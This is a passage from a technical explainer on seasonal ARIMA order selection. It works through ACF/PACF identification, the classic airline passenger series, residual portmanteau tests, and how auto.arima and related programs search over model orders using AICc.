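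Moving-average terms give the opposite pattern. With q moving-average terms, w(t) and w(t−k) share no errors when k is greater than q, so the ACF cuts off after lag q. The PACF tapers off because an invertible moving-average model is equivalent to an autoregression on infinitely many past values. Seasonal terms produce the same patterns at multiples of s.

| Terms in the model | ACF | PACF |
|---|---|---|
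| p autoregressive | Tapers off | Stops after lag p |
| q moving-average | Stops after lag q | Tapers off |
| Both kinds | Tapers off | Tapers off |
| P seasonal autoregressive | Tapers off over lags s, 2s, 3s | Stops after lag Ps |
| Q seasonal moving-average | Stops after lag Qs | Tapers off over lags s, 2s, 3s |

Sample values are never exactly zero, so plots usually show limits at ±2/√n for a series of n values, which is about two standard errors if the true value is zero. For the ACF, a better standard error also allows for the autocorrelations at shorter lags, using the same formula as the M4 seasonality test.

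Penn State applies these rules to 600 months of flow in the Colorado River. The series has no clear trend, so one seasonal difference is enough. The PACF of the differenced series has a spike at lag 1 and little else until about lag 11, and the ACF tapers over the early lags. This pattern suggests p = 1. The ACF also has a cluster of negative spikes around lag 12 that does not recur at lag 24, and the PACF tapers over lags 12, 24 and 36. This suggests Q = 1. The resulting model is (1,0,0)(0,1,1)12.

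The cluster around lag 12 is typical of multiplicative models. The pattern at the first few lags reappears on both sides of lag s, scaled by the autocorrelation at lag s. With one ordinary and one seasonal moving-average term, this produces the side peaks at lags 11 and 13 described in the first section. When both terms are autoregressive, the extra spike is in the PACF. In Penn State's example of a monthly model with φ = 0.6 and Φ = 0.5, the PACF has clear spikes at lags 1, 12 and 13 and none afterwards, and its value at lag 13 is −φΦ, or −0.30.

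### Why mixed models are hard to recognise

When a model has both autoregressive and moving-average terms, p and q can't be read directly from the plots, because the autoregressive part keeps the ACF from cutting off and the moving-average part keeps the PACF from cutting off. With φ = θ = 0.5, for example, the ACF runs 0.71, 0.36, 0.18 and the PACF runs 0.71, −0.31, 0.15 over the first three lags. Anderson (1977), in *The Box-Jenkins approach to time series analysis*, simulated 80 values from this model and found that the sample functions differed considerably from the theoretical ones. He follows Box and Jenkins in assuming that p + q is rarely more than 2, so when neither function cuts off, he tries one term of each kind by default.

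Mixed models also allow terms that cancel. If x(t) is white noise, so that x(t) = e(t), then it is also true that

$$x(t) - 0.5\,x(t-1) = e(t) - 0.5\,e(t-1).$$

White noise, x_t = w_t, can also be written as x_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + w_t − 0.5w_{t−1}. University of New Mexico's *Introduction to Time Series Analysis* points out that this looks like a model with p = q = 1, although the series has no structure. Any other number could replace both 0.5s, so the data can't determine the coefficients. Anderson therefore advises against raising p and q at the same time, since the estimates become unstable and the software may fail to converge.

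### The airline series

The standard example is the monthly number of international airline passengers, in thousands, from January 1949 to December 1960. *Seasonal Model for the Airline Series*, in SAS's 1999 documentation, lists all 144 values and works through the model identification.

The first step is to take logarithms, which makes the seasonal swing much steadier. The gap between the busiest and quietest months grew from 44 thousand passengers in 1949 (148 thousand against 104 thousand) to 232 thousand in 1960. In logarithms, it grew only from 0.35 to 0.47.

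The logged series still has a trend and a yearly pattern, so the example takes one ordinary and one seasonal difference. This leaves 131 values with a mean of 0.0003 and a standard deviation of 0.046, so the model doesn't need a constant.

In the ACF of these 131 values, the two largest spikes are −0.341 at lag 1 and −0.387 at lag 12. If both are cut-offs, then q = 1 and Q = 1, and the model is (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12. The first section expanded this model as

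$$w(t) = e(t)+\theta e(t-1)+\Theta e(t-12)+\theta\Theta e(t-13).$$

To find its theoretical autocorrelations, write down w(t) and w(t−k), and add up the products of the coefficients on the errors they share. With σ² for the variance of the errors, the variance of w(t) is

$$\gamma(0) = (1+\theta^2)(1+\Theta^2)\,\sigma^2.$$

At lag 1, the two values share e(t−1) and e(t−13). At lag 12 they share e(t−12) and e(t−13). At lags 11 and 13 they share a single error, so the covariances are

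$$\gamma(1) = \theta(1+\Theta^2)\sigma^2,\qquad \gamma(12) = \Theta(1+\theta^2)\sigma^2,\qquad \gamma(11)=\gamma(13)=\theta\Theta\sigma^2.$$

Dividing by the variance gives

$$\rho(1)=\frac{\theta}{1+\theta^2},\qquad \rho(12)=\frac{\Theta}{1+\Theta^2},\qquad \rho(11)=\rho(13)=\rho(1)\,\rho(12).$$

With θ = −0.40 and Θ = −0.56, ρ(1) is −0.40/1.16 = −0.345, and ρ(12) is −0.56/1.3136 = −0.426. The side peaks are the product of ρ(1) and ρ(12), 0.147. All other autocorrelations are zero.

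| Lag | Theoretical value | Sample value | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.345 | −0.341 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.202 | 0.196 |
| 11 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.209 |
| 12 | −0.426 | −0.387 | 0.209 |
| 13 | 0.147 | 0.152 | 0.230 |

The agreement is good at lags 1, 12 and 13, and the gap at lag 11 is less than one standard error. But the peaks at lags 11 and 13 are both inside the significance limits, so an analyst who looked only for significant spikes would have missed them. The multiplicative form comes from convention as much as from the plot.

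The spike at lag 3 is just outside the limits, and the model does not account for it. One such value among fifteen lags could easily occur by chance. Anderson adds that neighbouring sample autocorrelations are correlated with each other, so chance spikes tend to come in groups.

The same formulas give rough coefficient estimates from the plot. Solving θ/(1 + θ²) = −0.341 gives θ = −0.39 (the other solution, −2.54, is not invertible), and solving for the seasonal term gives Θ = −0.47. Since θ/(1 + θ²) cannot exceed 0.5 in absolute value, a lag-1 autocorrelation such as −0.7 would rule out a single moving-average term.

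An analyst could also defend (1,1,0)(0,1,1)12, because the PACF is −0.341 at lag 1 and −0.013 at lag 2, which looks like the cut-off of a single autoregressive term. Such a term with φ = −0.34 implies an autocorrelation of 0.12 at lag 2, close to the sample value of 0.105. The textbook moving-average model implies an autocorrelation of zero and a PACF of −0.135 at that lag. The autoregressive model therefore matches the plots slightly better at lag 2, but the standard error is 0.1, so the plots rule out neither model. The two models produce nearly the same series when the coefficient is this small.

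The seasonal part has the same problem. The autocorrelation at lag 24 would be about 0.15 with P = 1 and zero with Q = 1, but its standard error is at least 0.117, so 131 values are too few to tell the two apart reliably.

### Fitting the model and checking its errors

The 2025 version of SAS's *Seasonal Model for the Airline Series* estimates the (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12 model by maximum likelihood, giving coefficients of 0.402 and 0.557 with standard errors of 0.080 and 0.084. R's convention reverses the signs, which gives θ = −0.40 and Θ = −0.56, the same as Stoffer's estimates. The 1999 version used least squares and got −0.40 and −0.61. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.037, so the two coefficients explain about a third of the variance of the differenced series.

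The next step is to check whether the model's errors, or residuals, look like white noise. The analyst plots their ACF and usually adds a single test of several autocorrelations at once, which statisticians call a portmanteau test. Box and Pierce proposed the first version in 1970. The usual one now is the Ljung–Box test, from Ljung and Box (1977), in *On a Measure of Lack of Fit in Time Series Models*. For n residuals with autocorrelations r(1) to r(m), the statistic is

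$$Q^{*} = n(n+2)\left[\frac{r(1)^2}{n-1}+\frac{r(2)^2}{n-2}+\dots+\frac{r(m)^2}{n-m}\right].$$

If the model is right, Q* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are m minus the number of autoregressive and moving-average coefficients in the model, here m − 2. The coefficients are subtracted because fitting them removes some of the correlation that the true errors would show by chance.

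Box and Pierce had used n times the plain sum of squares, which comes out too small in short series. In simulations by Ljung and Box with 50 values and 20 lags, the older test rejected a correct model 1.3% of the time and the new one 6.1%, when both should have rejected it 5% of the time.

For the airline model, SAS gives the first six residual autocorrelations as 0.022, 0.024, −0.125, −0.129, 0.057 and 0.065. With n = 131, the Ljung-Box statistic is about 5.6. This is below the 5% critical value of 9.49 for 4 degrees of freedom, so the test does not reject the model. The statistic for the differenced series, before the model was fitted, was 23.3.

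| Lags tested | Q* | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.56 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 8.49 | 10 | 0.58 |
| 18 | 13.23 | 16 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 24.99 | 22 | 0.30 |

One residual autocorrelation, 0.219 at lag 23, is outside the limits of ±0.175. About one in twenty should fall outside them by chance, so an analyst would normally ignore it.

### What a passed test is worth

A model that passes its diagnostic checks is, in Anderson's words, "not, of course, proved correct, but just shown to be plausible". The tests often have low power, so they can miss a wrong model. Ljung and Box generated series of 100 values from a model with two autoregressive terms, with coefficients of 1.2 and −0.35, and fitted only one term. Their test detected the mistake 72% of the time with 10 lags and 57% of the time with 30, since the extra lags mostly add noise. Fitting the second term and testing whether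 its coefficient was zero detected the mistake 94% of the time, so it is better to test directly for a particular fault when an analyst suspects one.

*The Multiple Testing Problem for Box-Pierce Statistics* (McElroy and Monsell, 2012) shows that some wrong models leave no autocorrelation at the lags tested, so even unlimited data won't make the test reject them. The paper also describes the opposite problem, false alarms from running many tests. The US Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment program printed more than 20 of these tests at once, one for each number of lags, and 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The real rate is lower because each test includes all the shorter lags, which makes the results highly correlated.

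A model can pass the portmanteau test and still forecast poorly, as the airline series shows. Franses (1991), in *Seasonality, non-stationarity and the forecasting of monthly time series*, noticed that all 36 monthly forecasts in Box and Jenkins's example were too high. He suspected that the seasonal difference was a mistake and fitted an alternative with d = 1, no seasonal difference and a fixed effect for each month. Estimated on the first nine years, both kinds of model passed the portmanteau test. The alternative forecast the last three years only slightly better, with a root mean squared error of 0.079 in logarithms against 0.081, and 32 of its 36 forecasts were still too high. Much of the error probably arose because growth in passenger numbers fell from 12% in 1957 to only 3% in 1958, the first forecast year, which neither model could have predicted.

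Franses's simulations are stronger evidence against relying on the test. He generated 100 series with fixed monthly effects and fitted a doubly differenced model, which was always wrong, to 120 values of each. At the 5% level, the test rejected the model for 17 of the 100 series when it used 24 lags and for 26 when it used 12. In a second set of 100 series with a different seasonal pattern, it rejected the model for 13 and 26 series. Many of the models that passed at the 10% level then produced three years of forecasts that were nearly all too high or nearly all too low.

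Skipping the residual check does not necessarily make forecasts less accurate. Makridakis and Hibon seasonally adjusted 1,001 series and fitted the same simple model, such as one with a single autoregressive term, to all of them. The forecasts were at least as accurate as those from a program that followed the Box–Jenkins steps.

### Different analysts, different models

The method often leaves several acceptable models, and its only rule for choosing among them is to prefer fewer parameters. Penn State's notes on quarterly Australian beer production compare four sets of orders on the differenced and detrended series. All four leave acceptable residuals, and only the seasonal moving-average coefficient is significant in any of them. The notes favor the model with the lowest AIC over the one with the smallest squared error, partly because it is simpler, but another analyst could reasonably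 drop its non-significant autoregressive term.

Even careful work can lead to the wrong orders. Anderson simulated a series of 200 values with two autoregressive terms and found a partial autocorrelation of −0.160 at lag 3, just outside the limit of 0.141. When he fitted a third term as a check, its coefficient was also significant, so the evidence supported a model he knew to be wrong. With fewer data, the usual mistake is to leave terms out. *Estimating the ARMA orders*, an online tutorial, reports an automatic search on 100 simulated series of 100 values each, with true autoregressive coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1. The search found both terms only 22 times and chose a single term 71 times. An analyst reading the plots would do no better, because the PACF at lag 2 is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2.

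Anderson recommends at least 40 observations, and rather more for seasonal models. He says that identifying all four orders of a seasonal model is extremely difficult for non-experts, and that even skilled analysts usually go through the modelling cycle several times. His own model for the daily share price of the chemical company ICI had a seasonal period of 7. He found this hard to explain because the stock exchange has a five-day week.

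Current practice relies less on the plots. The *Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average (ARIMA) Tutorial* in the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, uses the last significant lags of the PACF and ACF only to set the largest p and q worth trying. It starts from p = q = 1 and suggests refining the choice with scores such as AIC.

The method is also slow. In the M-Competition, a 1982 comparison of forecasting methods, an expert needed about an hour per series, according to Makridakis and Hibon, so the organisers applied the Box–Jenkins method to only 111 of the 1,001 series. At that speed, one analyst would need about fifty working years to get through the 100,000 series of the M4 competition. Makridakis and Hibon found that an automatic program's forecasts for the same 111 series were about as accurate as the experts'.

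## How does an automatic search choose the orders?

An automatic search fits many seasonal ARIMA models to the same differenced series, scores each one on how well it fits and how many parameters it uses, and keeps the model with the lowest score, so nobody has to choose the orders from plots. The best-known program that does this is R's auto.arima, which several Python libraries copy. Hyndman and Khandakar, who wrote it, had in mind businesses that must forecast a thousand or more product lines every month and may have nobody trained to model them by hand.

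### Scoring the candidates

Adding a term never lowers the maximized likelihood L, so the likelihood alone would always favor the largest model. Three criteria correct for this with a penalty:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + k\log n$$

Here n is the number of values left after differencing, and k is the number of estimated parameters, which are the p + q + P + Q coefficients, the variance of the errors, and the constant if the model has one.

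AIC adds a penalty of 2k, where k is the number of estimated parameters, because the fitted log-likelihood overstates the model's performance on new data. Estimated parameters adapt to the noise in the data, so in a long series the fitted log-likelihood is on average about k/2 higher than the true parameters would give. On new data from the same process, the estimates do worse than the true parameters by about the same amount. The total overstatement is therefore about k, which becomes 2k because AIC uses twice the log-likelihood. In a short series the overstatement is larger than k, so AICc, the corrected version, adds a further penalty.

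For the airline model on the logged passenger series, n is 131 and k is 3 (θ, Θ and the error variance), so the AICc correction is 2 × 3 × 4 / 127 = 0.19. This matches the fit in Donnie's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of Air Passengers*, which has an AIC of −483.40 and an AICc of −483.21. With 24 values and 6 parameters, the correction would be 2 × 6 × 7 / 17 = 4.94.

| Total penalty | 131 values, 3 parameters | 24 values, 6 parameters |
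|---|---|---|
| AIC | 6 | 12 |
| AICc | 6.19 | 16.94 |
| BIC | 14.63 | 19.07 |

In the short series, the sixth parameter alone adds 3.6 to the AICc penalty and only 2 to the AIC penalty.

With 131 values, an extra coefficient improves AIC if it cuts the error variance by more than about 1.5%, and BIC if it cuts the variance by more than about 3.7%. A useless coefficient also reduces the variance a little by chance. In a long series, this reduction is enough to improve AIC about 16% of the time. At n = 131, it is enough to improve BIC less than 3% of the time, so BIC tends to choose smaller models.

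Donnie also fitted two larger models to the logged series. Adding two autoregressive terms to the airline model raised the log-likelihood by 1.4, less than the 2 needed to lower AIC with two extra coefficients. Adding a seasonal autoregressive term raised it by only 0.3. Both criteria are therefore lower for the airline model, AIC by 1.1 and 1.5 points and BIC by 6.9 and 4.4.

Programs count parameters in slightly different ways. Hyndman and Khandakar's formula leaves out the error variance, which lowers every model's AIC by 2 and does not affect the ranking. The omission would affect comparisons by AICc, whose correction grows faster than k, but the current R code counts the variance. IMSL's *Automatic ARIMA selection*, the documentation of a commercial numerical library, writes the AICc penalty as 2kn/(n − k − 1), which is the same quantity rearranged.

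### How many models there are to try

By default, auto.arima allows p and q up to 5 and P and Q up to 2. That makes 6 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations once d and D are fixed. An exhaustive search also requires p + q + P + Q to be at most 5, which reduces the number to 96:

| P + Q | Seasonal pairs (P,Q) | Pairs (p,q) that still fit | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
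| 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If d + D is 0 or 1, the search tries each combination with and without a constant, so the total is 192. With two differences, a constant would give the forecasts a quadratic trend, so the software leaves it out. For quarterly data the total is a little smaller, because the code keeps p and q below the seasonal period so that non-seasonal terms don't duplicate seasonal ones.

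Fitting 96 models takes little time for one monthly series but far too long for a hundred thousand series, or for one hourly series with a weekly period. auto.arima therefore searches exhaustively only if the user asks it to.

### The stepwise search

The default is a stepwise search, which starts from a few simple models and moves to a better neighboring model whenever it finds one. Hyndman and Khandakar describe the search for seasonal data as follows.

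1. Fit four starting models: (2,d,2)(1,D,1), (0,d,0)(0,D,0), (1,d,0)(1,D,0) and (0,d,1)(0,D,1). Include a constant if d + D is at most 1. The model with the lowest score becomes the current model.
2. Try up to 17 variations on the current model. Eight of them change P, Q or both by one, eight change p, q or both by one, and the last adds the constant or removes it.
3. As soon as a variation has a lower score, make it the current model and return to step 2.
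4. Stop when no variation improves the score.

In step 3 the search takes the first improvement it finds, which may not be the largest, so the result can depend on the order in which it tries the variations. R's code, in *R/newarima2.R*, tries seasonal changes before non-seasonal ones, and within each group it tries removing a term before adding one. It also keeps a list of the models it has fitted, so it never fits the same one twice.

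The current code differs from the published algorithm in several ways:

| | Published algorithm | Current R code |
|---|---|---|
| Score | AIC | AICc |
| Starting models | Four | Four, plus (0,d,0)(0,D,0) without a constant if the others have one |
| Choice of D | Canova–Hansen test | Seasonal strength above 0.64 |
| Smallest root allowed | 1.001 | 1.01 |
| Maximum number of models | None given | 94 |

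A typical search stops well before the limit of 94 models. If a search reaches the limit, the function returns the best model found so far, with a warning.

The limit of 5 on p + q + P + Q applies only to the exhaustive search. The first model the stepwise search tries, (2,d,2)(1,D,1), has a total of 6, so the exhaustive search never fits it and can end with a worse score than the stepwise search. An analyst who wants the exhaustive search to cover the same models has to raise the limit.

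### Models the search rejects

The search gives a model an infinite score if the fitting routine fails, the software can't calculate standard errors for the coefficients, or the model is too close to a unit root. For the last check, the code finds the roots of the autoregressive and moving-average polynomials, the values of B that make each polynomial zero. A root with an absolute value of 1 corresponds to a unit root or to the limit of invertibility, so the code rejects any model with a root smaller than 1.01 in absolute value.

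With one ordinary autoregressive term, the root is 1/φ, so the search rejects a φ above 0.990. The published limit of 1.001 would have allowed φ up to 0.999, which is hardly different. The change matters a great deal for seasonal terms. The polynomial 1 + ΘB¹² has twelve roots, all with absolute value |Θ|^(−1/12), which falls below 1.01 once |Θ| exceeds 0.887.

| Seasonal period | Largest seasonal coefficient, current limit | Largest seasonal coefficient, published limit |
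|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 0.887 | 0.988 |
| 24 | 0.788 | 0.976 |
| 52 | 0.596 | 0.949 |
| 168 | 0.188 | 0.845 |

These figures apply to a model with a single seasonal autoregressive or moving-average term. For hourly data with a weekly period, the current limit allows almost no seasonal terms, so any weekly pattern in the forecasts must come from the seasonal difference.

The limit can also cause problems for monthly series with a stable seasonal pattern. The seasonal-strength rule usually gives such a series an unnecessary seasonal difference, and the best-fitting Θ is then close to −1. The code discards the whole model instead of moving Θ back to −0.887, so the search selects other orders that fit less well.

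### What short series allow

*R/newarima2.R* also limits the orders by the length of the series. Besides requiring more than two cycles for D = 1, it caps P and Q at the length divided by 3s, rounded down, and p and q at a third of the length.

| Monthly values | Largest possible D | Largest possible P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 25 to 35 | 1 | 0 |
| 36 to 71 | 1 | 1 |
| 72 or more | 1 | 2 |

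With two years of monthly fan sales, the search therefore can't choose any seasonal term. The largest p is 5, so no autoregressive term reaches back twelve months, and the forecasts for next summer have no proper summer peak. The seasonal naive forecast needs only one year of data and would at least repeat last year's peak. With weekly data, the search needs more than two years to choose a seasonal difference and three years to choose any other seasonal term.

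These limits are cautious, but AICc would penalize large models heavily anyway. With 26 months of data and d = D = 1, only 13 differenced values remain, and the AICc correction for six parameters is 14 points.

If a series has fewer than ten values, the first starting model has at most one nonseasonal autoregressive term, at most one nonseasonal moving-average term, and no seasonal terms. If it has three or fewer, the software uses AIC instead of AICc, because the AICc formula doesn't work when the number of values is close to the number of estimated parameters.

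### The approximate fit for long series

Software finds the maximum likelihood by trying many coefficient values, and each trial requires a pass through the whole series. The exact calculation treats the values and errors from before the start of the data as unknown and tracks how uncertain they are. When a series has more than 150 values or a seasonal period above 12, auto.arima uses a faster fit called conditional sums of squares. This method sets the unknown early errors to zero, calculates the later errors in turn, and chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of their squares.

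The code then scores each model with

$$\text{AIC} \approx \text{offset} + n\log\hat\sigma^2 + 2k,$$

where σ̂² is the estimated error variance. To find the offset, the software fits the model that has only the differences, with no autoregressive or moving-average terms, by exact likelihood. The offset is the same for every candidate. It puts the scores on roughly the scale of the exact ones but has no effect on the ranking.

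Setting the early errors to zero does little harm if the resulting mistake dies out quickly. With one seasonal moving-average term, each cycle multiplies the mistake by |Θ|. After five cycles, 5.5% of it remains when Θ is −0.56, but 44% remains when Θ is −0.85. The approximation is therefore least reliable for series that cover only a few long cycles, which are also the slowest to fit exactly.

After the search, the software refits the winning model by exact likelihood. If this fit fails or has a root that is too small, it moves down the list until a model passes. It doesn't compare the exact scores of the leading candidates, so a model that ranked first because of approximation error stays first. The code comments recommend turning off both the approximation and the stepwise search for users who have a single series and some time to spare.

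### A search that stops too early

*Estimating the ARMA orders* lists every score from a stepwise and an exhaustive search on a simulated series of about 1,000 values. The true model has two autoregressive terms and no moving-average terms. Both searches used the approximate fit because the series is long.

| Model | Stage of the stepwise search | Approximate AICc |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0,2) | Start | 2824.88 |
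| (0,0,0) | Start | 4430.87 |
| (1,0,0) | Start | 2842.79 |
| (0,0,1) | Start | 3690.51 |
| (0,0,0), no constant | Start | 4602.31 |
| (1,0,2) | Neighbor | 2827.42 |
| (2,0,1) | Neighbor | 2825.24 |
| (3,0,2) | Neighbor | 2830.18 |
| (2,0,3) | Neighbor | 2826.50 |
| (1,0,1) | Neighbor | 2825.44 |
| (1,0,3) | Neighbor | 2829.36 |
| (3,0,1) | Neighbor | Rejected |
| (3,0,3) | Neighbor | 2825.77 |
| (2,0,2), no constant | Neighbor | 2829.54 |

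The first model scored best of the five starting models, and none of its nine neighbors beat it, so the search stopped after 14 fits. The exhaustive search fitted the 21 pairs with p + q at most 5, each with and without a constant, for a total of 42 models. It chose the true orders, (2,0,0), with a score of 2823.77.

The stepwise search missed this model because q would have had to fall from 2 to 0, and the model in between, (2,0,1), scored 0.36 worse than the current one. The search moves only to better neighbors, so even this small difference kept it from reaching q = 0.

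The approximation made the barrier harder to cross. After exact refitting, the AICc was 2831.23 for (2,0,2) and 2827.58 for (2,0,0), a gap of 3.7 points, but the gap between their approximate scores was only 1.1. The approximation error was 6.4 points for one model and 3.8 for the other, and this difference of 2.6 points is larger than most of the gaps between the leading candidates.

The harm in this case is small. The two extra coefficients raised the exact log-likelihood by only 0.2, and the standard errors of the autoregressive coefficients in the larger model are above 1, a sign of terms that nearly cancel. An analyst reading the output would see that something was wrong, but the search does not use the standard errors.

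### The search on the airline series

On the logged airline series, auto.arima chooses d = D = 1 and selects (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12, the textbook model, which is also one of its four starting models. The search uses exact likelihoods because the series has 144 values and a period of 12, and it leaves out a constant because the series is differenced twice.

The model with no terms scores about 50 points worse, as the standard deviations of the differenced series (0.046) and of the errors (0.037) imply. The purely autoregressive start, (1,1,0)(1,1,0)12, would explain roughly a quarter of the variance, judging by the sample autocorrelations at lags 1 and 12, while the airline model explains about a third. Once the airline model is current, it has ten neighbors within the limits, and the code tries them in this order:

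| Change | Model |
|---|---|
| Q down | (0,1,1)(0,1,0)12 |
| P up | (0,1,1)(1,1,1)12 |
| Q up | (0,1,1)(0,1,2)12 |
| P up, Q down | (0,1,1)(1,1,0)12 |
| P up, Q up | (0,1,1)(1,1,2)12 |
| q down | (0,1,0)(0,1,1)12 |
| p up | (1,1,1)(0,1,1)12 |
| q up | (0,1,2)(0,1,1)12 |
| p up, q down | (1,1,0)(0,1,1)12 |
| p up, q up | (1,1,2)(0,1,1)12 |

None of them has an AICc below −483.21. The second, for example, has an AICc of −481.60, based on Donnie's AIC for the same model. The search takes 14 fits, compared with 96 for the exhaustive search.

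Auto.arima takes logarithms only if the user asks for them, and on the raw passenger numbers it chooses different orders. In an analysis on RPubs, a site where R users publish their work, both searches on the raw series chose (2,1,1)(0,1,0)12, with an AICc of 1018.17. The stepwise search needs at least two moves to reach these orders from any of its four starting models.

The chosen model has no seasonal terms apart from the seasonal difference, and its moving-average coefficient is −0.98. A value so close to −1 nearly cancels the ordinary difference, which suggests that d = 1 was unnecessary. The corresponding root is 1.018, just large enough to pass the check.

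In the same analysis, a manual search of 60 combinations of p and q, with the seasonal part fixed, then found a lower AICc of 1016.49 for (3,1,3)(0,1,0)12. The exhaustive search had not tried this model because its six terms exceed the limit. Even with a higher limit, auto.arima would have rejected the model, because the published coefficients give its moving-average polynomial two roots with an absolute value of 1.000.

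The AIC values for raw and logged data look impossible to compare, at 1017.85 and −483.40, because the likelihood depends on the units of the data. A standard adjustment puts them on the same scale:

$$\text{AIC}_{\text{adjusted}} = \text{AIC}_{\text{log}} + 2\sum\log y(t),$$

where the sum covers the 131 months that remain after differencing. Here the sum is about 735, and the adjusted AIC of the logged model is about 987. This is some 30 points better than the raw model, a much larger gap than any between rival sets of orders on the same scale. For this series, the decision to take logarithms matters more than the choice of p, q, P and Q.

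The seasonal adjustment program X-13ARIMA-SEATS can make this decision automatically. In a package test logged by win-builder (2025), a service that checks R packages, it chose logarithms and the (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12 model for the airline series.

### Hannan–Rissanen, TRAMO and X-13ARIMA-SEATS

Automatic selection is older than auto.arima. According to Hyndman and Khandakar, Hannan and Rissanen proposed a method in 1982 that avoids most of the slow fitting. Moving-average terms are hard to estimate because the errors they refer to depend on the unknown coefficients. If the errors were known, an ordinary regression would be enough.

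Hannan and Rissanen therefore start by fitting a long autoregression, which needs no moving-average terms, and keep its residuals as estimates of the errors. They then regress w(t) on its own past values and on the past residuals, once for each candidate pair of p and q, and compare the candidates with a criterion such as BIC. Each regression has a direct solution, so the method can screen many models in the time one maximum-likelihood fit takes.

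Gómez extended the method to multiplicative seasonal models in 1998, and he and Maravall built it into the program TRAMO, which looks for the model with the lowest BIC. X-13ARIMA-SEATS includes a procedure based on TRAMO. The output from SAS's version of X-13 follows the same sequence of steps as auto.arima. The program first identifies the unit roots, which in the example gives one ordinary and one seasonal difference, and then prints all the models it examined and the best five. An analyst can use the best five to see how close the decision was, while auto.arima provides this information only if the user turns on tracing.

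Some commercial programs, such as Forecast Pro and Autobox, have automatic ARIMA searches that their makers have not published. Forecast Pro's search was an entry in the M3 competition.

### Ports and grid searches

The Python library pmdarima reproduces auto.arima's stepwise search with some different defaults, such as scoring models with AIC and choosing D with the OCSB test. The documentation of scalecast, another Python library, shows pmdarima choosing (2,1,1)(0,1,0)12 for the raw airline series, with an AIC of 1017.847, the same result as in R. StatsForecast, Nixtla's Python library, translates the R code more closely and compiles it to run faster.

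In R, the seasonal period is stored with the series. Both Python libraries take it as a separate setting that defaults to 1. A user who forgets to change it gets a non-seasonal model with no error message, and a benchmark run this way would make ARIMA look much worse than it is.

Wolfram's function for fitting time series models offers both a stepwise and a grid search and uses AIC by default. It includes a constant only if d and D are both zero, so its default forecasts for a series with a steady trend and d = 1 have no drift. auto.arima also tries the model with drift. The two programs can therefore choose the same six orders and still give different forecasts.

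Minitab, a statistics package, fits every model in a grid. If a model with a constant fails, Minitab tries it again without the constant, according to its *Methods for Forecast with Best ARIMA Model*. Minitab's *Example of Forecast with Best ARIMA Model for a seasonal model* uses the logarithms of 108 months of airline passenger numbers. The numbers are around 17 million a month, so this is not the classic airline series. The search sets d = D = 1 and allows p and q up to 2 and P and Q up to 1. The best of the 34 ranked models is (0,1,1)(1,1,0)12, with an AICc of −480.69.

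The ranking contains a mistake. The model (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12 comes 22nd, with a log-likelihood of 213.0, but the same model without the seasonal moving-average term has a log-likelihood of 237.9. Setting Θ = 0 turns the larger model into the smaller one, so the larger model's maximum must be at least as high. The fitting routine evidently stopped before it reached that maximum.

With a log-likelihood of at least 237.9, the airline model's AICc would be −469.6 or lower. The airline model would rank first if the seasonal term added 11.4 to its log-likelihood, as it does in the same table for the model with two autoregressive terms. An exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the best score only if every fit succeeds. Hyndman and Khandakar defend rejecting models that cause errors, arguing that a model that is hard to fit is probably bad. In Minitab's example, however, the fit failed without an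 error, and the model was probably good.

### Removing the seasonality before the search

Seasonal terms account for most of the computation. For monthly data with one term of each kind, including the seasonal terms increases the covariance matrix used to compute the exact likelihood from 4 entries to 196. Searching over seasonal orders also raises the number of candidate models from 21 to 96.

Google's ARIMA_PLUS handles seasonality with an improved version of STL, because Cheng and colleagues considered seasonal ARIMA too slow and memory-intensive. It then fits ARIMA models to the remaining trend for every pair of p and q up to a maximum sum, with and without drift if d = 1, and keeps the model with the lowest AIC. The maximum sum is the main control on running time, because raising it adds more models, and the added ones are slower to fit.

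The seasonal component needs its own forecast. For a weekly pattern in daily data, the program splits the component into one series for each day of the week and extends each with a simple trend method such as double exponential smoothing. A Monday peak that has grown for years can therefore keep growing in the forecast. Patterns within the month are harder because months have different lengths, so the program interpolates every month to 30 points, runs STL, and converts the result back to calendar days.

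The design can forecast 100 million series in an hour and a half on Google's cloud, or more than 18,000 per second. At that rate, the 100,000 series of the M4 competition would take about six seconds. The speed comes partly from running on many machines at once, which any local method can do because it fits each series separately.

A seasonal ARIMA model estimates the seasonal and ordinary terms together, so each can adjust to the other. ARIMA_PLUS extracts the seasonal pattern first, then searches for p and q as if that pattern were known exactly, so any error in the pattern passes into the series used in the search. It also computes prediction intervals from the trend model's errors alone, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about future seasonality only to the extent that it appears in those errors.

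## Does the search find the orders that forecast best?

An automatic search can lose accuracy in three ways. It can stop before it reaches the model with the lowest AICc, as the stepwise search did on the simulated series in the previous section. Extra computing time helps only with this first problem. The model with the lowest AICc can also forecast worse than one the search rejected. Finally, a short series may contain too little information to tell the candidates apart, whatever selection rule the forecaster uses.

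### What a lower AICc is worth

The best evidence on how stopping the search early affects forecast accuracy is indirect. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, ran exhaustive searches on 50,045 monthly series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions and forecast each one 18 months ahead. They repeated the search with eight different limits on p + q + P + Q, and each time chose the model with the lowest AICc.

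| Limit on p+q+P+Q | Combinations of orders | Series with a new choice | MASE | Interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – | 0.962 | 8.97 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 15 | 77% | 0.938 | 8.73 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 35 | 65% | 0.933 | 8.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 70 | 55% | 0.931 | 8.76 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 126 | 47% | 0.932 | 8.80 | 16 |
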